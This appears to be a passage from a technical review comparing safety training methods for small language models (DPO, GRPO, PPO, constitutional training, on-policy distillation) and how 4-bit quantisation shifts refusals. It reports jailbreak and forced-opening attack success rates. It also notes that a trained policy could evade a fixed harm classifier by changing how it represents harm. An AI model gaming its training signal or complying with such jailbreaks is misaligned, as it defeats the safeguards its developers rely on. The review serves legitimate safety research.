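All three rows have the same starting model, but their training data differ. The causal GRPO run took its harmful requests from HEx-PHI, which Zhang used as a test set, while the DPO model was trained on a different collection. Zhou and colleagues also copied the SFT and DPO figures for seven of the eight attacks from other papers and reran only the attack on the opening. Any difference in the number of attempts or in the judge would affect the comparison.

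The 37-point gap is too large for such differences to explain entirely, but it doesn't isolate the effect of using GRPO instead of DPO, because the GRPO model trained on attacked prompts, including forced openings and optimised text, and was then tested on some of the same attack families. A developer could also use DPO with attacked prompts, by training on pairs where the prompt includes a harmful opening and the preferred response is a refusal. The GRPO model still failed 26.3% of the time against an attack from outside its training families, which hides the request in code.

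The table of results probably also contains a copying error, because another baseline has exactly the same success rates under three attacks for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The main experiments do not count refusals of harmless prompts. They instead test mathematics, coding and truthfulness, where a cautious model has little reason to refuse.

The closest thing to a PPO baseline is Llama-2-7B-Chat, which Meta trained with RLHF. The eight attacks had an average success rate of 33.8% against this model, and further training with causal GRPO reduced the rate to 12.1%. Because the RLHF model is also the starting point, the comparison measures the effect of extra safety training, but not how PPO would have performed with the same attacked prompts and penalty.

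The penalty falls when the model stops writing harmful text. If the internal states come from the policy in training, the penalty also falls when the policy learns to represent harm in a way that the fixed classifier misses. Reward models have the same problem, and testing with an independent classifier after training would reveal it.

In *AdversariaL attacK sAfety aLIgnment*, Khanna, Kumar and colleagues (2025) report an even smaller benefit from DPO. On their benchmark of 9,000 adversarial prompts, DPO reduced the attack success rate from 67.4% to 63.8% for Llama-3 8B and from 65.1% to 61.7% for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Their own method, GRACE, adds a loss that separates the internal representations of safe and harmful answers, and they report relative reductions of up to 39%.

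The DPO pairs came from the same benchmark, so the small gain is surprising. One reason may be that only 2,700 of the 9,000 prompts are jailbreaks. The others are meant to take control of the model's behaviour or make its answers less accurate, and learning to refuse harmful requests does little against those. GRACE also had extra training examples from a knowledge test and a collection of toxic text.

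Khanna and colleagues say they freeze the base model and train only an added "alignment head" and the weights that combine the model's layers. They don't clearly explain how this changes the model's answers. Their reference list also includes an article by "John Doe and Jane Smith", which looks like a placeholder. The paper is weak evidence for GRACE, and its DPO figures are only slightly more trustworthy.

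DPO looks weak in the studies by Chen, Zhou and Khanna, but it was the baseline, and each team had a reason to tune its own method more carefully. In experiments by Janiak and colleagues, DPO removed most harmful answers on new fixed prompts when the training pairs contrasted a clearly safe answer with an unsafe one. None of these teams attacked a DPO model trained on data of that quality.

### PPO, DPO and constitutional training under the same attack

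None of these studies trains the same starting model separately with PPO, DPO and a constitutional method and then attacks the three resulting models. The closest comparison of DPO with reinforcement learning is the one on Qwen3-8B, where GRPO led by a few points on fixed prompts. Chen and colleagues cite QA-LIGN, which breaks a constitution into questions, but do not test it.

There is even less direct evidence for constitutional training. Hugging Face tested one well-known jailbreak on ten prompts, and the attacks in *Open Character Training* aimed to break a persona, not a refusal. ThinkSafe and OPSA are the most similar methods with proper attack results. Both turn a written instruction into training data or a training signal, but the instruction is only to refuse, and the model never has to judge or revise an answer by a principle.

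There is no obvious reason for constitutional training to make safety training deeper. It usually consists of SFT followed by DPO or PPO, so its effects are also concentrated on early tokens. The model is also usually trained on the final revision without the harmful draft, so it is never trained to recover from a harmful start. Starting some training examples partway through the draft might help, as it seems to have done for Zhou and colleagues, but the resulting model would need a separate test for needless refusals.

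A fair experiment would fit on modest hardware. It would use one model of 1 to 2 billion parameters and one set of harmful and harmless prompts. The same judge would label answers for DPO and for PPO's reward model, once from a constitution and once from human preferences. Each finished model would then be tested with the same attacks and the same number of attempts. If the budget allows only one attack, it should be one that adapts to the model's answers. OPSA reduced attack success to zero on two models when the attacker controlled the opening, but the adaptive attack still succeeded on 25% and 16% of requests.

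## How released small models were aligned and compressed

Well-known small models usually went through several training stages, and most were trained partly on text that a larger model wrote or scored. Many users then run a 4-bit copy, whose refusals can differ from those of the model the developer tested.

| Model | Stages after pre-training | Where the training signal came from |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3, 3B | reasoning text, SFT, a variant of DPO, weight averaging | public datasets and answers from larger models |
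| Olmo 3 Instruct, 7B | SFT, DPO, reinforcement learning | other language models, then checkable answers |
| AFM 3 Core, 3B | SFT, reinforcement learning, training with rounded weights | not stated |
| Qwen3, 0.6B to 14B | SFT on a teacher's answers, on-policy distillation | a larger Qwen3 model |

### SmolLM3 and Olmo 3 used DPO in the middle

Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025) gives an unusually complete training recipe. After pre-training, the team trained the model for four passes over 35 billion tokens of reasoning text, then four passes over 1.8 billion tokens of SFT data. They used Qwen3-32B to generate reasoning examples where these were scarce.

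The preference stage used anchored preference optimisation (APO), a variant of DPO that did better in the company's own tests. Preference pairs without reasoning came from a public dataset. For pairs with reasoning, Qwen3-32B generated every preferred answer and Qwen3-0.6B every rejected one, so no judge had to rank them, but neither answer came from the model being trained.

The model had become worse at handling long documents, mainly because of the reasoning stage. To fix this, the team averaged the weights of several APO checkpoints, then blended the result with a checkpoint from before SFT in a 90:10 ratio. Averaging needs no training, but it moves the model a tenth of the way back to a version without SFT or preference training. Hugging Face reports no safety scores, so the effect on refusals is unknown.

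Pre-training on 11.2 trillion tokens took 384 H100s 24 days, or about 221,000 GPU-hours. At the same speed per token, the reasoning stage would take about 2,800 GPU-hours and SFT about 160. At $3 per GPU-hour, the SFT run would cost roughly $480, which a small team could afford, but it probably couldn't afford the earlier stages.

Ai2, a non-profit research institute, trained the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct with SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. *Olmo 3* (2025) lists the same order for the version that reasons before answering. In Interconnects' *Olmo 3*, one of the developers describes DPO as "highly iterable, cheap, and stable". Ai2 reports that the Instruct model's score on a mathematics test rose from 65.1 after SFT to 79.6 after DPO and 87.3 after reinforcement learning. DPO raised the score more than reinforcement learning did, but it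 came earlier, when there was more room to improve.

Outside researchers have rerun these stages. *WildTrace* (2026) trained the DPO model on eight GPUs in one pass, with $\beta=5$. Under the standard DPO loss, the implied preference reaches 88% when the log-ratios differ by 0.4 at that setting, compared with 20 at $\beta=0.1$. Values this high are usually used with a loss that averages over tokens, so a developer should check which loss the software uses before copying the value.

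In March 2026, Ai2 followed Olmo 3 with a 7-billion-parameter model with a new architecture, described in *Introducing Olmo Hybrid* (2026). Ai2's model card, *OLMo Hybrid 7B*, lists SFT and DPO versions of the Instruct model but none trained with reinforcement learning. DPO was evidently good enough for a release, though this one was mainly meant to test the architecture.

### Apple's on-device model used reinforcement learning

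*AFM 3 Core* replaced the model of about 3 billion parameters described in *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025). Apple trained the new model with SFT and several stages of reinforcement learning but did not name the algorithm or the source of the rewards. In-house graders preferred the new model's text answers on 45.6% of prompts and the older model's on 23.3%.

Apple compressed the model with quantisation-aware training, which uses rounded weights in the forward pass during training so that the model can adapt to the rounding error. For safety, the company describes alignment training in many languages, separate guardrail models for each language and testing by native speakers, but gives no scores. Even a good safety score for the finished product would be weak evidence about Apple's reinforcement learning, because a guardrail model can block harmful answers that the language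 model would have given.

These choices reflect what was practical for each team, so they aren't evidence of which method best resists attacks. Hugging Face wanted a recipe that others could reproduce and considered reinforcement learning an obstacle to that, while Ai2 valued being able to rerun DPO quickly.

### How the small Qwen3 models learned from larger ones

Alibaba trained its largest Qwen3 models in four stages, two of them reinforcement learning. The last stage combined rule-based rewards with scores from a 72-billion-parameter judge model and from a reward model trained on human preferences. For the models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, Alibaba replaced all four stages with distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher" (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025, *Qwen3 Technical Report*).

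*Off-policy distillation* is SFT on answers the teacher generated. The student learns what a good answer looks like, but its training data doesn't show how the teacher would continue from the student's own mistakes.

*On-policy distillation* deals with those mistakes. The student generates an answer, and the teacher computes a probability for every possible next token at each position in it. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The loss can be the same as in OPSA, with a larger model in place of the instructed copy.

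Suppose the student makes an error at token 300 of a 1,000-token solution. Reinforcement learning with a checkable answer gives the whole solution one low score, which also penalises the 299 good tokens before the error. In distillation, the teacher's probabilities favour a different continuation at token 300, so the correction applies at that token.

Yang and colleagues compared on-policy distillation with reinforcement learning, using only mathematics and coding prompts. Both methods started from the same 8-billion-parameter model, which had already undergone off-policy distillation. AIME is a mathematics competition, LiveCodeBench tests programming, and GPQA-Diamond has difficult science questions.

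| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA-Diamond | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-policy distillation only | 55.0 | 42.8 | 42.0 | 55.6 | not given |
| Then reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 55.5 | 52.9 | 61.3 | 17,920 |
| Then on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 65.5 | 60.3 | 63.3 | 1,800 |

Distillation scored higher on every test with a tenth of the GPU-hours. At $3 an hour, that is $5,400 instead of about $54,000.

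The saving probably came from needing far fewer answers, because each answer takes more arithmetic in distillation than in GRPO. With a student of $N$ parameters and a teacher of $M$, generating, scoring and training on an answer of $T$ tokens takes $8NT+2MT$ operations. For an 8-billion-parameter student and a 32-billion-parameter teacher, the total is $16NT$. GRPO takes $8NT$ when a program supplies the reward and there is no reference model.

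The report also claims that distillation widens the range of problems the student can solve. Its evidence is that the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts rose with distillation, from 90.0% to 93.3% on AIME 2024 and from 83.3% to 86.7% on AIME 2025, but did not change with reinforcement learning. Each AIME test has 30 problems, so each rise is one extra problem.

The comparison is strong evidence for distillation in mathematics and coding, where the teacher was already much better than the student. It included no DPO run, human preferences or safety test, and it provides little evidence about teaching a model to refuse.

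Alibaba used the same two kinds of distillation for the small models in its *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), but its current small models may be trained differently. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.5 small models* (2026) covers four successors with 0.8 to 9 billion parameters, and rated the largest as the most intelligent model under 10 billion at the time. Qwen's model card for that model highlights large-scale reinforcement learning. Alibaba may still use distillation, because a small model can benefit from such training either directly or by copying a teacher that went through it.

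### The choice between RLHF and DPO when a strong teacher exists

A teacher model provides a training target for every token, while preference pairs and reward models provide a signal about whole answers. If a suitable teacher already behaves as the developer wants, the developer can train the small model to imitate it instead of repeating the preference training someone else has done. The choice between RLHF and DPO then matters mostly for training the teacher.

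On-policy distillation also reduces the problem of answers missing from the preference data. When the student starts to generate something strange, the teacher assigns it a low probability.

The developer's options depend on access to the teacher. On-policy distillation needs the teacher's probabilities for the student's text, which usually means having the teacher's weights. It is also much simpler if both models use the same tokenizer. If the teacher only returns text, the developer can still use its answers for SFT or as the preferred responses in DPO, as Hugging Face did. Karouzos and colleagues found that DPO added nothing to SFT on a teacher's summaries, so it makes sense to test the SFT model before adding a preference stage.

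Based on the figures in the worked example, a 1.5-billion-parameter student with LoRA needs about 1.0 GB of memory at 4 bits, and a frozen 7-billion-parameter teacher needs another 3.5 GB. Both would fit on a consumer graphics card with room for activations and the generation cache, though rounding the teacher's weights to 4 bits makes its predictions slightly less accurate.

On-policy distillation needs more hardware when the teacher is very large. *Confucius3-Math* (2025) notes that using DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher would require at least one extra eight-GPU server just to run it. Its developers used only reinforcement learning, which took 13,109 GPU-hours and cost about $26,000. This avoids a second server, but the training would take 68 days on the single server they describe.

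Distillation can also fail during training. In *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026), standard on-policy distillation of Qwen3-0.6B on logic puzzles improved at first, then collapsed midway and never caught up with the teacher. A modified version avoided the collapse. With a 1.7-billion-parameter student, it raised the AIME 2024 score from 10 to above 41 in 150 updates, while GRPO reached about 25. The teachers in these experiments had already gone through GRPO on the same kind of task, so the developer saves that computation only if someone else has already trained the teacher.

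RLHF and DPO remain useful when no available teacher model has the desired behaviour, for example because the developer wants a different policy on medical questions. A student model may also inherit its teacher's weaknesses, including vulnerability to jailbreaks.

### Apertus and its charter

ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre used written principles to align Apertus, their fully open model, at 8 billion parameters. The Decoder's *Swiss AI Initiative introduces Apertus as a fully open language model* reports that the team used a "Swiss AI Charter", based on Swiss constitutional values, to align the model on sensitive topics.

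This differs from how Anthropic used its principles in 2022. Judges can usually agree on whether an answer explains how to break into a wifi network, but they will find it harder to agree on whether an answer about immigration is fair. A small model trained on their scores will learn the judges' idea of fairness. A model could follow the charter closely on such questions and still comply with a jailbreak, so charter adherence and refusal need separate tests.

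The institutions released Apertus 1.5 on July 24, 2026 (CSCS, 2026). EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes it as an update that incorporates feedback from the first release. According to Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland*, the update strengthens adherence to the document, now called the Apertus Charter. It also improved instruction-following and added an optional mode in which the model reasons before answering. Either change could make answers fit the charter better, even if the preference training did not change.

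Researchers could isolate the charter's effect by training the same starting model with and without charter-based scores, then having people compare the answers without knowing which model wrote them. Apertus's open training data and code make this more feasible than it is for most models. Running the new version takes some extra work, because the Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus v1.5 8B* directs users to modified versions of the usual software.

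### Refusals before and after 4-bit quantisation

By 2026, flagship phones from several makers could run models of up to about 4 billion parameters at 4 bits per parameter, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026). At 4 bits, a 3-billion-parameter model takes about 1.7 GB, including the scaling constants, compared with 6 GB at 16 bits.

*Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) is the most careful test of how quantisation affects refusals. It compared three models with their 4-bit copies in two settings. In the "forced start", the models continued from the first eight tokens of a compliant answer to each of 562 harmful requests. In the other, they answered 400 jailbreak prompts freely. A larger model judged the answers. The table shows the change after quantisation, in percentage points.

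| Model | Harmful answers, forced start | Compliance with jailbreaks | Refusal of harmless prompts in jailbreak style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | +6.2 | −2.3 | −1.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.0 | −10.3 | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | −1.6 | +3.8 | −8.6 |

Only two of the changes in the first two columns were statistically significant, and they were in opposite directions. Qwen2.5-3B's rate of harmful answers after a forced start rose from 18.0% to 24.2%. Llama-3.2-3B's compliance with jailbreaks fell from 45.0% to 34.8%, but it also refused more harmless prompts written in the same style. The 4-bit Llama therefore seems more likely to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, but no better at distinguishing harmful prompts from harmless ones.

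The size of the Qwen2.5-3B change is uncertain. Based on human labels, it was 19.4 points, with a 95% interval from 6.0 to 33.4. Many answers hit the 128-token limit just as the model began to comply, and Kaya marked these as harmful more often than the judge did. Kaya was the only human labeller, but didn't know which copy had written each answer.

Even at 8 bits, the judge's label changed on 3 to 10% of the forced-start prompts, because rounding can alter an early word and, with it, the rest of the answer. The labels changed in both directions, and the overall rates barely moved. Finding a few requests that only the compressed model answers is therefore not enough to show that it is less safe.

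### Why builds of the same size behave differently

Kaya also tested whether any disturbance of the weights would have the same effect. If $E$ is the rounding error that quantisation adds to the weights $W$, one can build a model with weights

$$W+aE$$

and vary $a$. The 4-bit model has $a=1$, and $a=-1$ reverses every error. In both affected models, behaviour changed almost in proportion to $a$, and reversing the error reversed the direction of the estimated change. Random errors of the same size changed behaviour by close to zero on average.

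The pattern of rounding therefore matters, which explains how two 4-bit copies of one model can differ. The evidence is weaker for Llama, where shuffling the real rounding errors still produced about half the drop in compliance on average. Q4_K_M, a 4-bit format from the llama.cpp software, did not significantly change the behaviour of either affected model. Kaya cites an audit by Kadadekar in which Q4_K_M builds changed refusal by no more than 3 points, while some other builds changed it by up to 57. Kharinaev and colleagues audited 66 compressed models and found no quantisation method that was consistently safest.

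The usual check on a compressed model compares the likelihood it assigns to ordinary text with the original's, and can miss these changes. With half the real compression error, Llama's likelihoods were almost the same as the original's, but it complied with jailbreaks 5.8 percentage points less often. Kaya recommends using 8 bits where memory allows, and otherwise testing each 4-bit build against its original.

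These results apply to copies that Kaya made by converting the 16-bit models with standard software. Meta also released its own compressed versions of Llama 3.2, some with quantisation-aware training, and those could behave differently. The results don't carry over to pruning, because removing weights disturbs a model differently from rounding them.

Kaya's three models differ in far more than their alignment method, so the study can't show whether refusals learned through DPO survive compression better than those learned through PPO or a constitution. The audits it describes compare quantisation methods and models, so they don't answer that question either. A developer could start with Olmo 3 without any new training, because Ai2 has released the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model after SFT, after DPO and after reinforcement learning. Quantising all three versions in the same way and comparing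 each with its unquantised original on harmful and harmless prompts would show whether a later stage makes refusals more fragile.
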